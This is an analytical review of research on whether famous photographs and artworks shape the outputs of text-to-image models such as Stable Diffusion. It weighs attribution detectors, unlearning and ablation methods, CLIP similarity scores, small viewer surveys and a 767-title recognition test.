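| *Hindenburg disaster* | 14.6 | 8.0 | 32.8 |
| *A man on the moon* | 9.0 | 9.0 | 12.6 |
| *Afghan Girl* | 14.2 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| *Tank Man* | below 1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| *Migrant Mother* | below 1 | below 1 | 2.8 |
| *Vulture and the little girl* | below 1 | below 1 | 20.9 |
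| *Guerrillero heroico* | below 1 | below 1 | 69.4 |
| *Burning monk* | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 |

Only five photographs passed with all three prompts: the four at the top of the table and the one of Gandhi at his spinning wheel. Seven never passed, including *Burning monk*, *Saigon execution* and Robert Capa's *Falling soldier*. *Afghan Girl* did much better by name than by description, probably because the description left out the girl.

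The averages don't show how any influence is spread across the outputs. A score of 2.8% for *Migrant Mother* could mean all 50 outputs scored 2.8%, or that two scored 70% and the rest scored zero. The second case would mean the model occasionally produces something very like Lange's photograph, which would be a more interesting result.

Van Noord and Garcia conclude that the icons' influence is hard to find with attribution, even when the model is prompted for them. They also suspect that specific keywords matter more than a suitable description of the content, since Korda's portrait scored highly only when the prompt included "Che Guevara".

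### Is one percent a lot?

An equal share for each picture in the database would be 0.0001%, so a photograph that just reaches the cut-off has 10,000 times that. The Iwo Jima photograph scores 60%, more than the other million pictures combined. Someone could use the same table to argue that icons have an enormous influence on the outputs.

That would be a mistake too, because the size of the scores depends heavily on the calibration. With τ left at 1 and no cut-off for weak matches, Wang and colleagues found that no picture scored above 0.0003%, or about three times an equal share. They calibrated the scores to concentrate on a few pictures because they knew that one picture or a handful had a special influence on their fine-tuned models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has no such added picture, but the formula still divides the full 100% for every output, even if nothing in the database contributed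 to it.

A photograph's score also depends on how well other pictures match the output. If an icon and 199 other pictures matched equally well, each would get 0.5%, and the icon would miss the cut-off even if it matched perfectly. A random million pictures probably includes many soldiers but few groups of men raising a flagpole. This may partly explain why *Falling soldier* failed while the Iwo Jima photograph did so well.

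Copies of the same icon also split the score between them. The random million already contained Kevin Carter's *Vulture and the little girl*, so the database held two versions, and van Noord and Garcia report only the higher score. Their combined score could be up to twice the 20.9% in the table. Scores for individual pictures would probably be lower in the full LAION-400M, which has far more copies and lookalikes.

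Van Noord and Garcia wanted to know whether icons influence generated images more than other pictures do, but they give no comparable scores for other pictures. They could have added 26 little-known photographs to the database, described each in as much detail as the icons, and counted how many passed. If about 18 had passed, the result for the icons would show only that a detailed description produces a picture of what it describes.

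All the prompts targeted an icon, but the detector returns a score for every picture in the database. Those scores could partly show whether icons also affect pictures of other things. For example, prompts for the Soviet flag over the Reichstag might have produced images resembling the American flag-raising on Iwo Jima. However, the published table gives each icon's score only for its own prompts.

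### Likeness without influence

The detector compares a finished picture with the database without using any information about the model that made it, so the scores would be the same if a person had painted the picture. Its training examples were designed so that likeness and influence occurred together. For other pictures, likeness is its only evidence of influence.

For example, the title *Vulture and the little girl* alone produced pictures that the detector did not connect with Carter's photograph, while a description of a starving child watched by a vulture scored 20.9%. But van Noord and Garcia note that the pictures from the description do not match the original's composition or look, and that the score seems to depend mainly on shared content. Hardly any other picture in a random million would show both a starving child and a vulture. A model that had never trained on Carter's photograph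 could probably get a similar score from the same prompt.

The 69.4% for Korda's portrait has the same problem. It shows that the outputs looked more like this portrait than like almost anything else in the database, but the database probably contained few of the many other photographs of Guevara on the web.

The choice of model adds another uncertainty. Stable Diffusion 3.5's developers may have filtered some of the 26 photographs out of its training data, and the detector would still score them. The pictures that did shape the outputs could also be missing from the database. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on LAION pictures, so its outputs would have suited a LAION database better, and Van Noord and Garcia had already generated 3,900 of them for their other tests.

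News photographs are also unlike the detector's training examples, which were single objects and artistic styles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a gap between these cases and the influence of a whole training set. When they fine-tuned models on larger sets of unrelated pictures, success on the original examples predicted success with 10 or 100 pictures reasonably well, but less well with 1,000.

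The detector is likely to be reliable at detecting near-copies. When Wang and colleagues gave it known copies of training pictures, it assigned high scores to the originals and much lower scores to dissimilar pictures. If Stable Diffusion 3.5 had regularly produced near-copies of *Burning monk*, the photograph should have scored well above 1%, since the database contained few similar pictures. The low scores are therefore better evidence against copying than against weaker kinds of influence.

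### Working backwards from the output

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, define influence by what would happen without the pictures. A set of training pictures is influential for an output if a model trained from scratch without them can no longer produce that output. Searching for such sets directly would take an impossible number of training runs, so they start from the output. They adjust the model until it becomes worse at repairing the generated picture, while a penalty protects the rest of what it has learned. Then they measure the model's error on every training picture, and treat the pictures whose error rose most as the influential ones:

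influence score = error after unlearning the output − error before

Unlike the 2023 detector, this method uses the model itself. Wang and colleagues also checked it by retraining. They used a model trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs and generated 110 pictures. For each picture and each attribution method, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training photographs that the method ranked highest, then trained a new model without them. The table gives the average increase in error on the generated picture, in thousandths:

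| How they chose the pictures to remove | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 2023 detector, built on CLIP | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 detector, built on DINO, another image encoder | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 9.8 |

Removing 4,000 random photographs did no more damage than removing 500, so the 3.5 seems to be a background level that comes from simply training a new model. Above that level, removing the 500 photographs chosen by the detector did roughly 40% to 60% as much damage as removing those chosen by unlearning, so likeness is a real but fairly poor guide to influence. The CLIP version of the detector was only slightly better than plain CLIP similarity.

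The 2024 unlearning method did much worse in a later comparison. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) removed the 2% of training pictures that each method ranked as most influential for an output, retrained the model, and compared the new output with the old one. They scored each method by how reliably its removals changed outputs more than random removals did, where 50% is chance. Across their three datasets, the 2024 method scored between 51% and 55%, plain CLIP similarity between 65% and 72%, and their own version of unlearning between 76% and 90%.

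Serrà and colleagues rebuilt the older method and tuned its settings on only one of the datasets, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They also used tiny pictures, at most 64 by 64 pixels. Even so, a method that can fall from the best result in one study to near chance in another isn't yet a reliable way to judge icons.

### Captions again

Unlearning is also slow. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* that tracing one output takes over two hours on a training set of about 100,000 pictures. At that speed, tracing the 3,900 outputs that van Noord and Garcia tested would take about a year on one processor. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict the rankings that unlearning would produce. It takes about 19 milliseconds per output on the same training set.

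They then applied the approach to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAION-400M. For each output, they selected 100,000 candidate pictures by CLIP similarity and ranked them by unlearning. The appearance of the pictures had been important for predicting the smaller model's rankings, but the program could not predict Stable Diffusion's rankings well without the captions. Retraining Stable Diffusion to check the rankings was too expensive, but the importance of captions fits the fine-tuning experiments, in which captions strongly affected what a model could reproduce. The detector in the 26-photograph study, however, ignores captions.

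The faster program would make it practical to repeat that study on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It would still not show how much influence each picture has, because it predicts only how the pictures rank. *Tank Man* could rank first among 400 million pictures and make very little difference to the output.

### Can a single picture make a detectable difference?

*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) describes a way to remove the influence of single pictures without retraining. Dai and Gifford trained about 22 small diffusion models, each on a different half of the data, and averaged their predictions to generate a picture. Each training picture was used in a different combination of models. To remove all trace of a picture, they switched off every model trained on it and generated the output again from the same starting noise. In some tests they instead removed all the pictures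 of one celebrity or by one artist.

They found that the largest change any single removal made to an output shrank as the training set grew. With 8,192 training pictures of handwritten digits or clothing, some outputs closely resembled a training picture, yet removing that picture made no visible difference. In a separate experiment with purely black and white digits, 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed identical in every pixel no matter which of 190 groups of training pictures they removed. Extending the trend to 100 million pictures, they estimate that removing even the most influential source would make an imperceptible difference.

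This extrapolation goes far beyond their largest training set, which had 162,770 pictures. Their models also took no text prompt. With a prompt, a handful of pictures that share an unusual caption can matter a great deal, as the memorized pictures show. A model could hardly produce a near-copy of one photograph from the headline about a young hippo if it had never trained on that photograph. But the data probably contained many copies of it, and removing one might change nothing. For the same reason, a fair test of *Migrant Mother*'s influence would have to remove all its copies together.

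Chance differences between training runs make small effects even harder to detect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training twice on the same data can produce different models. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the part of a model's behaviour that comes from this randomness as fundamentally impossible to attribute to data. To show that *Tank Man* had an effect, the outputs of a model trained without it would therefore have to differ from the original's by more than those of another model trained on the full data.

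When Serrà and colleagues retrained diffusion models without a random 40% of the data, the new models produced pictures strikingly similar to those from the original models when given the same starting noise, so most training pictures are evidently replaceable. They also looked for training pictures that influenced many different outputs, as an icon would if it affected unrelated pictures. The lists of influential pictures for different outputs overlapped little more than chance would predict. However, they used standard research datasets, which lack the thousands of copies that make icons unusual on the web.

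Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, give a more exact definition of one picture's influence. They imagine two models, one trained with the picture and one without it, and add noise to the output in question:

influence = average of (prediction with the picture − prediction without it)²

The average covers many noise levels and patterns. Liu and colleagues estimate this quantity without training the second model, and a faster version of their method takes milliseconds per output. They tested it on the same three research datasets as Serrà and colleagues, so it is unclear how well it would work on billions of web pictures.

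### Removing a whole group

The effects of groups of similar pictures are easier to detect. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) compares models trained without one artistic style to models trained without an equal number of random pictures. Removing the style changed how the models processed new pictures in that style more than removing random pictures did. This suggests also treating an icon as a group, made up of its copies, crops and parodies.

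*GUDA* (2026) applies this kind of test to Stable Diffusion 1.5, using pictures in 60 styles. One model was fine-tuned on all the styles, and others on 59, each with a different style missing. The differences between the full model and each of the others are a standard for checking faster estimates of each style's influence. The same design could leave out photographs instead of styles, to compare the influence of *Tank Man* with that of an ordinary photograph that has as many copies.

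All the *GUDA* models started from the same pretrained Stable Diffusion model, so leaving a style out of the fine-tuning did not remove what the model had already learned about it. If that model had already been trained on *Tank Man*, the comparison would show only the effect of training on the photograph again. A proper test would have to start with an untrained model, probably a much smaller one, and use a dataset in which the researchers controlled every copy of the photograph.

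## How far the outputs resemble the photographs, by measurement and to viewers

Most of the evidence about icons comes from comparing outputs with the original photographs, because nobody has yet trained one model with the copies of a famous photograph and another without them. Besides running the attribution detector, van Noord and Garcia used CLIP to measure how similar all 7,800 outputs were to the photographs, and they asked eight people to look at 52 of the outputs.

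### Two averages

The first measure is the average similarity between the icon and the outputs for one prompt:

icon similarity = [cos(I, G₁) + cos(I, G₂) + … + cos(I, G_N)] ÷ N

Here I is the CLIP embedding of the icon, and G₁ to G_N are the embeddings of the N outputs (50 for each prompt and model). The second measure is the average similarity of the outputs to each other:

group similarity = sum of cos(G_j, G_k) over all pairs of outputs ÷ number of pairs

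Suppose someone generates three pictures from the title "Tank Man". One looks much like the photograph, with a similarity of 0.90, and the other two are cartoon tanks, each with a similarity of 0.60 to the photograph. The icon similarity is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.70. If the first picture has a similarity of 0.55 to each cartoon, and the cartoons have a similarity of 0.85 to each other, the group similarity is (0.55 + 0.55 + 0.85) ÷ 3 = 0.65.

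If an icon strongly influenced the outputs, both scores should be high, because the outputs would all look like the icon. The icon similarity should be low if the model hadn't learned the icon.

For comparison, van Noord and Garcia also collected 50 pictures per prompt from Google Images and 50 from Have I Been Trained, a website that searches LAION-5B by text. These are the averages over the 26 photographs:

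| Pictures | Similarity to icon, name | Similarity to icon, description | Similarity to each other, name | Similarity to each other, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.643 | 0.745 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.652 | 0.735 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Google Images | 0.762 | 0.754 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| LAION search | 0.670 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

The LAION figure of 0.165 for descriptions is an artefact of failed searches and is not evidence of which pictures LAION contains. Have I Been Trained found no pictures for some of the descriptions, and each empty search was averaged in as a similarity of zero. If the successful searches averaged 0.67, as they did with names, only about six of the 26 descriptions returned anything. The group similarity fell by about the same proportion, which fits this explanation. Van Noord and Garcia suspect that the website looks for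 the query's words in the captions, and few captions would contain every word of a long description.

On average, the outputs made from names were clearly less similar to the icons than Google's results were, but those made from descriptions were almost as similar. Van Noord and Garcia conclude that the outputs from descriptions are highly similar to the icons, which overstates the result. Google's results included many copies of the icons, along with book covers, related photographs and pictures of the photographers. The copies would score near 1 and the pictures of photographers far lower, so a set of outputs could reach the same average without a single near-copy.

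De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic calculate the share of outputs whose CLIP similarity to the original is above 0.7, rather than an average, which could hide a few very close outputs among many unrelated ones. The same calculation for the 26 photographs would show whether the models' outputs ever come close to any of them.

If the icon were just another member of a group of images, it would be about as similar to the others as they are to each other. This was the case in the LAION search by name, where the images had a similarity of 0.670 to the icon and 0.65 to each other. Google's results were more similar to the icon (0.762) than to each other (0.71). But the outputs of Stable Diffusion 3.5 had an average similarity of 0.85 to each other and only 0.652 to the icon. The model drew much the same thing each time, usually not the photograph. Descriptions narrowed this gap but did not close it.

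Part of the gap may be unrelated to the photographs being iconic. Van Noord and Garcia suggest that strong guidance made the outputs more alike. Pictures from the same model may also share a look that CLIP detects. Even an unknown photograph of the same scene might therefore have shown some gap from the outputs.

### What counts as a high score

CLIP gives fairly high similarity scores even to pictures that have little in common, so a score of 0.65 indicates less resemblance than it might seem to. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, in all possible pairs and found an average similarity of 0.47. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average of about 0.3 for pictures from the same collection, so the baseline seems to depend on how it is measured.

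The outputs made from names score above both baselines, but neither baseline is quite right for news photographs. Any two black-and-white pictures of soldiers probably resemble each other more than a picture of a pizza resembles one of a giraffe. A better baseline would be the similarity between each icon and the outputs meant for the other 25. Van Noord and Garcia computed the embeddings needed for this comparison but do not report it.

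The wording of the prompts also complicates the comparison between names and descriptions, because every description began with "Photograph of" and the names did not. A third type of prompt put "A photograph of" before the name, which raised the icon similarity to 0.692 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.678 for 3.5. That gain is almost half of the improvement from name to description for the older model, and about a third for the newer one. A good part of the benefit of descriptions may therefore come from asking for a photograph.

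The rest isn't necessarily evidence of the icon's influence either. As with the attribution scores, a prompt that lists an icon's content can raise the similarity even if the model never trained on the icon.

### Eight viewers

The viewers were volunteers aged 25 to 30: four from China, two from the Netherlands, and two from the Philippines and the United States. None had seen the generated pictures before. For each photograph, van Noord and Garcia randomly picked one Stable Diffusion 3.5 output made from its name and one from its description.

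The viewers first saw each output without the original. They chose its historical context from five options and its theme from a list that included war, protest and suffering. They then said whether they knew the picture the output was based on, and anyone who answered yes had to name or describe that picture.

Viewers chose the right historical context 55.8% of the time. They said they recognised the original in 13% of cases when the output came from a name and 26% when it came from a description. In four cases, the viewer's description showed that they had a different picture in mind.

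Van Noord and Garcia compare the 55.8% with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. This baseline is too low. A language model generated the four wrong options from the output, two of them plausible contexts and two that clearly didn't fit, so a viewer who ruled out the obvious mismatches and then guessed would be right a third of the time. But because the plausible wrong options were based on the output rather than the original photograph, one of them could have fitted a badly distorted output better than the right answer did.

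These are some of the results for individual photographs, in percent:

| Photograph | Right context, name | Right context, description | Recognised, name | Recognised, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A man on the moon* | 100 | 100 | 86 | 71 |
| *V-J Day in Times Square* | 71 | 100 | 0 | 83 |
| *Tank Man* | 33 | 100 | 0 | 71 |
| *Guerrillero heroico* | 0 | 100 | 0 | 57 |
| *Afghan Girl* | 100 | 100 | 50 | 29 |
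| *Hindenburg disaster* | 100 | 86 | 17 | 14 |
| *Saigon execution* | 86 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| *Migrant Mother* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the percentages are sixths or sevenths, so each output apparently received only six or seven answers, though the study had eight viewers. One person's answer shifts a result by 14 to 17 percentage points. *Afghan Girl*'s seemingly much worse result with the description than with the name is the difference between three viewers out of six and two out of seven.

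Choosing a single output adds more uncertainty. If 10 of a model's 50 outputs came close to an icon, a random pick would have an 80% chance of missing them. The high group similarity reduces this problem, since most outputs for a prompt were alike, but an occasional close match is still possible.

Nearly everyone chose the right context for the *Hindenburg disaster* outputs, but only one viewer for each output reported recognising the photograph behind it, which shows that viewers could identify the event without knowing the photograph. Many other photographs and films show the airship, and the outputs may have resembled those just as much.

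Viewers may recognise an icon because of what the prompt asked for. The description of *V-J Day in Times Square* asks for a sailor kissing a dental assistant in 1945. Almost any picture of that scene would remind people of Alfred Eisenstaedt's photograph, whether or not the model had trained on it. Five of six viewers recognised the photograph in the output from the description, but none did when the prompt was only its name. The photograph's average attribution score for the description was only 2.3%.

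### The moon and the migrant mother

Viewers' responses differed most between *A man on the moon* and *Migrant Mother*. Six of seven viewers recognised the moon photograph from the output prompted with its name, and five of seven from the output prompted with its description. All seven chose the right context for both outputs. Nobody recognised *Migrant Mother* or chose its context correctly with either prompt, although "suffering" was the most common choice of theme for both outputs.

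The moon photograph had several advantages over *Migrant Mother*. According to Smits and Ros, it has more than four times as many copies online. Its name also almost describes it, and pictures of a man on the moon nearly all show an astronaut in a white suit on grey ground, so even competing pictures with similar captions would help the model produce something like the icon. Pictures that compete with *Migrant Mother* would lead the model to produce something very different from the original.

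However, this also makes the moon result less impressive. The output may have reminded viewers of the famous photograph even if other pictures from the Apollo missions influenced it as much. The test cannot separate the influence of one photograph from that of many similar ones.

### Do everyday words override the photograph?

Van Noord and Garcia argue that many of the failures occur because the ordinary associations of the words in the prompts override whatever influence the icon might have had. In their outputs, "migrant" always produced a person with dark skin, and prompts with "tank" or "soldier" mostly produced pictures that looked like cartoons or video games.

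Other research supports the idea that the word "migrant" steers models away from Lange's portrait. In *Using Generative AI to Investigate the Multimodal Representation of Refugees and Migrants*, Hart generated 144 pictures with a tool based on Stable Diffusion. The prompts combined "refugees" or "migrants" with six verbs, as in "migrants arrive". About 69% of the pictures showed 20 or more people, and the most typical one showed a mass of people walking towards the viewer. The plural nouns, and verbs such as "flood" and "pour", would encourage crowds, so the result only partly indicates what "migrant mother" evokes. But a model that learned the word from pictures like these would be unlikely to produce a close portrait of one tired woman.

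Sbabo and Bueno (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and otherness*, asked three image generators for a "Brazilian migrant in France". The DALL-E pictures they describe mostly show non-white men, often with the Eiffel Tower behind them. The test was small, and the nationality in the prompt may have had as much effect as the word "migrant".

The main difficulty for this explanation is that the description of *Migrant Mother* did no better with the viewers. It contained the phrase "destitute mother with her children", without the word "migrant". But "destitute" may have a similar effect. *A Friendly Face* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion mostly drew men with darker skin when the prompt contained the word "poor", and *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) notes the same tendency to depict poor people as people of colour. The description also left out the 1930s, the United States,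 the mother's hand near her chin and the children's hidden faces, so a person drawing from it would probably not have come up with Lange's photograph either.

There may also have been nothing to override. The model may have learned the photograph but been unable to retrieve it from an ambiguous title, or it may never have learned the photograph well enough to reproduce it. A prompt such as "*Migrant Mother* by Dorothea Lange, 1936" would help distinguish the two. If the portrait appeared, the title alone was the problem. If it didn't, the model had probably learned little about the photograph, though other wordings might still work.

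The portrait of Guevara fits the first possibility. None of the seven viewers recognised it when the prompt was its title, *Guerrillero heroico*, but four did when the prompt included his name. *Burning monk* is a counterexample. Its description names the monk, Quang Duc, and says that he is setting himself on fire, but only one viewer in seven recognised the photograph. The outputs showed him in colour and alone, while the photograph is black and white and includes a crowd. A distinctive name evidently isn't enough, perhaps because too few of the surviving captions contain it.

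A simpler explanation for the cartoon soldiers and tanks may be that the titles *Tank Man* and *Falling soldier* don't specify a photograph, and the web is full of game art. Adding "A photograph of" raised the average similarity across all 26 photographs, but van Noord and Garcia don't report similarity for these two separately. In the attribution test, the added words raised *Tank Man* from below 1% to only 1.3% and left *Falling soldier* below 1%.

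### Filters, captions and short prompts

The data processing described earlier could also explain some of the failures. Van Noord and Garcia raise this possibility, and note that searching LAION by name finds many pictures similar to the icons. Comparing the two models gives some evidence against a large effect. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 probably removed near-duplicates and replaced half of the captions, while the developers of 1.4 apparently did neither. If these steps had greatly weakened the link between the icons and their names, the newer model should have scored lower with names, but it scored slightly higher (0.652 against 0.643).

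This is weak evidence, because the newer model is better in other ways that could have made up for a loss. Still, it suggests that neither deduplication nor recaptioning is the main reason names work poorly.

A violence filter may have removed some of the icons, but it can't account for all of the failures. Of the six photographs that viewers didn't recognise with either prompt, only three show people who have been shot, stabbed or attacked with machetes. The other three are *Migrant Mother*, the Soviet flag over the Reichstag and the last photograph of the Chilean president Salvador Allende. Viewers also sometimes recognised *Alan Kurdi*, *Falling Man* and *Accidental napalm*, despite their disturbing subjects.

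Short prompts probably matter more. The name "Accidental napalm" doesn't mention a girl, and the model drew a soldier instead. None of the viewers chose the right context for that output, compared with 71% for the output made from the description. But longer prompts don't always help. The description of *Saigon execution* mentions the execution, the city and the Vietnam War, yet one viewer in seven chose the right context for the output made from it, while six in seven did for the output made from the name. With one output per prompt, this could easily be chance.

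Competing associations therefore seem to best explain the results for names made of everyday words, and missing detail seems to best explain the results for many of the other names, but neither explains the results for *Burning monk*.

### Old scenes in modern clothes

In a second survey, the viewers compared each output with the original photograph side by side. They rated their similarity from 1 to 5 for composition, emotional impact and colour, and for features of the main subjects, such as gender, ethnicity, social status and period. Gender matched best, probably because many prompts specified it. When a prompt didn't specify gender, the model usually generated men.

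The ratings for composition, emotional impact and colour were polarised. Some outputs for *Afghan Girl* looked very much like Steve McCurry's photograph, although they never had the girl's green eyes. Others differed from the original in nearly every respect. Van Noord and Garcia also found what they call a recency bias, a tendency to produce contemporary scenes rather than historical ones. In their example, the output for *Holocaust survivors* showed elderly people in modern coats instead of the prisoners in the photograph.

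But that output could be a reasonable response to the name. Recent pictures captioned "Holocaust survivors" often show elderly people at commemorations, because the survivors are now old. This example can't distinguish that explanation from a general tendency to make scenes look present-day.

In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) tested how models depict the past on a much larger scale. They generated 30,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX Schnell, using prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 1930s". A language model listed objects that would be out of place in each period, and three models that can answer questions about pictures checked for them. This method flagged 25% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 1930s. It agreed with human viewers 75% of the time, so the true rate is uncertain, but anachronisms are clearly common.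 The published examples from the three image generators include a 1930s scene with a laptop.

The same models nevertheless strongly associated the early twentieth century with black-and-white pictures, without being prompted to use them. Monochrome photographs made up 82% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 1910s and 79% of those of the 1930s. Among pictures of the 1970s, 85% were colour photographs.

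A date in the prompt therefore seems to bring back the look of a period, even if some objects are too modern. The names and descriptions of *Migrant Mother* and *Burning monk* didn't include a date. Adding one would be an easy way to test how much of the drift comes from the model and how much from the prompt. It could also make influence harder to measure, because a monochrome picture of a poor family in the 1930s would look more like Lange's photograph whether or not the model had learned it.

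### How many people know the originals?

Van Noord and Garcia do not report whether the eight viewers already knew the 26 original photographs, so a viewer who failed to recognise one in the outputs may never have seen it. The second survey showed the viewers all of the photographs and could have included the question. Van Noord and Garcia thank the viewers by name, and they appear to be research colleagues, who might know more icons than other people their age. Even so, they might not have known the 1960 photograph of the assassination of the Japanese politician Inejiro Asanuma, which none of them recognised in the outputs.

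The cultural historian Rutger van der Hoeven tested how well people know such photographs. He showed 25 that appear often in academic debates about icons to close to 3,000 people in 12 countries, including Brazil, China, India and the United States. A survey company chose the respondents to represent their countries by gender, age and education. Utrecht University's *Rutger van der Hoeven in the media with doctoral research* summarises the findings as shared recognition but different interpretations.

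Only four of the photographs were recognised by a majority: the hijacked plane flying into the World Trade Center, Buzz Aldrin on the moon, Korda's portrait of Guevara and the flag-raising on Iwo Jima. Close to half recognised *Accidental napalm* and *Tank Man*. Saleh and van Noord quote a definition of iconic photographs as those widely recalled and recognised across social groups and generations. By that definition, many photographs that scholars call iconic may not be iconic internationally.

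This changes what a good result in the viewer study would look like. Suppose that a model reproduced all 25 of van der Hoeven's photographs perfectly. Even if every respondent knew the top four and half of them knew each of the other 21, the average recognition rate would be only 58%:

(4 × 100% + 21 × 50%) ÷ 25 = 58%

These are the highest rates that the survey result allows, so the true ceiling would be lower. The 26% for outputs made from descriptions looks less poor against that ceiling than against 100%. The ceiling for van Noord and Garcia's viewers could be higher or lower, depending on how many of the photographs they knew.

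The results for individual photographs fit this concern. The average recognition rate was 57% for outputs made from descriptions of the four subjects that most people in van der Hoeven's survey recognised, and 21% for the other 22 photographs. For outputs made from names, the rates were 36% and 9%. The most famous photographs may influence the model more because they have more copies, or viewers may have recognised them from a rougher likeness because they knew them better. The study can't separate these two explanations.

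The answers about theme also lack a baseline. Van der Hoeven, quoted by Utrecht University, says one person may see a photograph as a picture of hunger and another as a comment on inequality. Viewers who disagree about the theme of an output might therefore have disagreed just as much about the original. Asking a second group the same questions about the photographs would have given van Noord and Garcia a baseline for both recognition and theme.

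## A wider test on 767 famous titles

The results for the 26 news photographs may not apply to other famous pictures, such as paintings or album covers. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic tested a much wider selection by prompting five models with the titles of 767 well-known works, ten times for each title. They measured how often the outputs resembled the work and how much of it they repeated. Among works with a single standard picture, 40% to 62% of the titles led to at least one close resemblance, depending on the model. Van Noord and Garcia tested different kinds of work and counted success differently, which may explain why they seem to have found far less influence.

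### How they chose the works

The list comes from Wikidata, a public database that records which language editions of Wikipedia have a page about each item. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic kept works with pages in more than 20 editions. Going by their percentages, 374 works have one standard picture: about 174 artworks, 175 albums and 25 news photographs. The other 393 are films, television series and animations, which each have many pictures.

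The links measure a work's fame, which doesn't always come from its picture. *Nighthawks*, Edward Hopper's painting of a late-night diner, is famous as an image, but an album may have pages in 30 languages because of its songs, even if few people could describe the cover. Almost half of the works with a single picture are albums, so many of them may not be iconic images in the usual sense.

The list is also mostly Western. About half of the works come from North America, another 39% from western, northern and southern Europe, and only 7% from East Asia. Wikidata covers English-speaking and Western culture more fully than other cultures, and web captions probably do too. The results could be quite different for works that are famous mainly in India or Nigeria.

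De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic used only the title as each prompt, leaving out the artist's name and other explicit cues, to test whether the title by itself evokes the work. Earlier results from Naseh and colleagues suggest why leaving out the name matters. For the prompt "Van Gogh almond blossoming", 87% of the outputs had a CLIP similarity above 0.7 to Van Gogh's painting. When they reworded the prompt as a full sentence about his vision of almond trees in early spring, the figure was 93%. Both prompts named Van Gogh, so it is hard to tell how much the other words contributed.

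Some of the titles name the person shown, but that doesn't guarantee success. SDXL produced generic portraits for Van Gogh's *Portrait of Père Tanguy*.

### Recognition and visual reuse

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic wanted to separate two things that a single similarity score mixes together: whether an output calls the work to mind, and how much of the original picture it repeats. For recognition, they compared the CLIP embeddings of the output and the original:

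recognition = outputs with a similarity above 0.7 ÷ all outputs for that title

They chose the cut-off by comparing reference pictures with each other. Pictures of the same work had an average similarity of 0.85, and pictures of different works averaged 0.47. A cut-off of 0.7 accepted about 96% of the same-work pairs and fewer than 1% of the different-work pairs. However, the different-work pairs contained only famous works, which mostly have different subjects. An ordinary painting of a woman with a small animal might be much more similar to Leonardo's *Lady with an Ermine* than an album cover is.

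To measure visual reuse, they divided each recognised output and the original into a four by four grid of patches and compared the patches using DINOv3, an image encoder that matches details better than CLIP. An output patch counts as reused if its similarity to any patch of the original is above 0.6. A swirl from Van Gogh's sky would therefore count even if the model had moved it to the other side of the picture.

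visual reuse = reused patches ÷ 16

combined score = recognition × (1 − visual reuse)

Suppose a model generates ten pictures for "The Starry Night" and eight of them have a similarity above 0.7 to the painting. If those eight reuse an average of four of their 16 patches, visual reuse is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, and the combined score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.60.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic tested the reuse score by pasting parts of 100 works into other pictures. The score was 0.97 for exact copies, 0.51 when half of the picture came from the original, 0.27 when a quarter did, and 0.02 for unrelated pictures. SSCD, the copy-detection network used in many memorization studies, averaged only 0.22 when a quarter was copied, well below the usual cut-offs, so the reuse score detects partial copying that SSCD tends to miss. But the pasted pieces were exact and came from the same kind of grid that the score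 uses, which made them easier to detect than a figure that a model has redrawn.

The combined score rewards a model for evoking a work without copying it. A developer worried about copyright may want that, but it is a poor measure of influence, because a perfect copy and a complete failure to evoke the work both score zero. Google's Imagen 4 evoked *Pillars of Creation*, the Hubble telescope's photograph of towering clouds of gas, in all ten outputs and reused every patch. Flux Schnell never evoked it. Both have a combined score of 0.00, while Stable Diffusion 3, which evoked the photograph every time but redrew much of it, has 0.73. The two parts of the score are more informative about influence than their product.

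### Results for the five models

These are the results for the 374 works with a single standard picture:

| Model | Titles recognised | Share of titles | Visual reuse | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 150 | 0.401 | 0.108 | 0.358 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 183 | 0.489 | 0.263 | 0.361 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 200 | 0.535 | 0.165 | 0.447 |
| SDXL | 214 | 0.572 | 0.214 | 0.450 |
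| Imagen 4 | 233 | 0.623 | 0.281 | 0.448 |

The shares in the table are more generous than the recognition formula suggests, because a title counts as recognised if just one of its ten outputs passes the cut-off. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also sorted the titles by another measure of how closely the outputs resembled the originals. The averages in that breakdown imply that about 35% of individual outputs passed the cut-off, compared with 52% of titles. Recognised titles therefore passed in about two-thirds of their attempts on average, which is too often for most of these successes to be luck.

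Visual reuse was fairly low. On average, recognised outputs from Flux Schnell reused about two of their 16 patches, and those from Imagen 4 reused between four and five. The models mostly redrew the famous works, so a search for near-copies would miss much of this influence. Stable Diffusion 2 made very few exact copies in the memorization tests, yet its outputs evoked almost half of these works.

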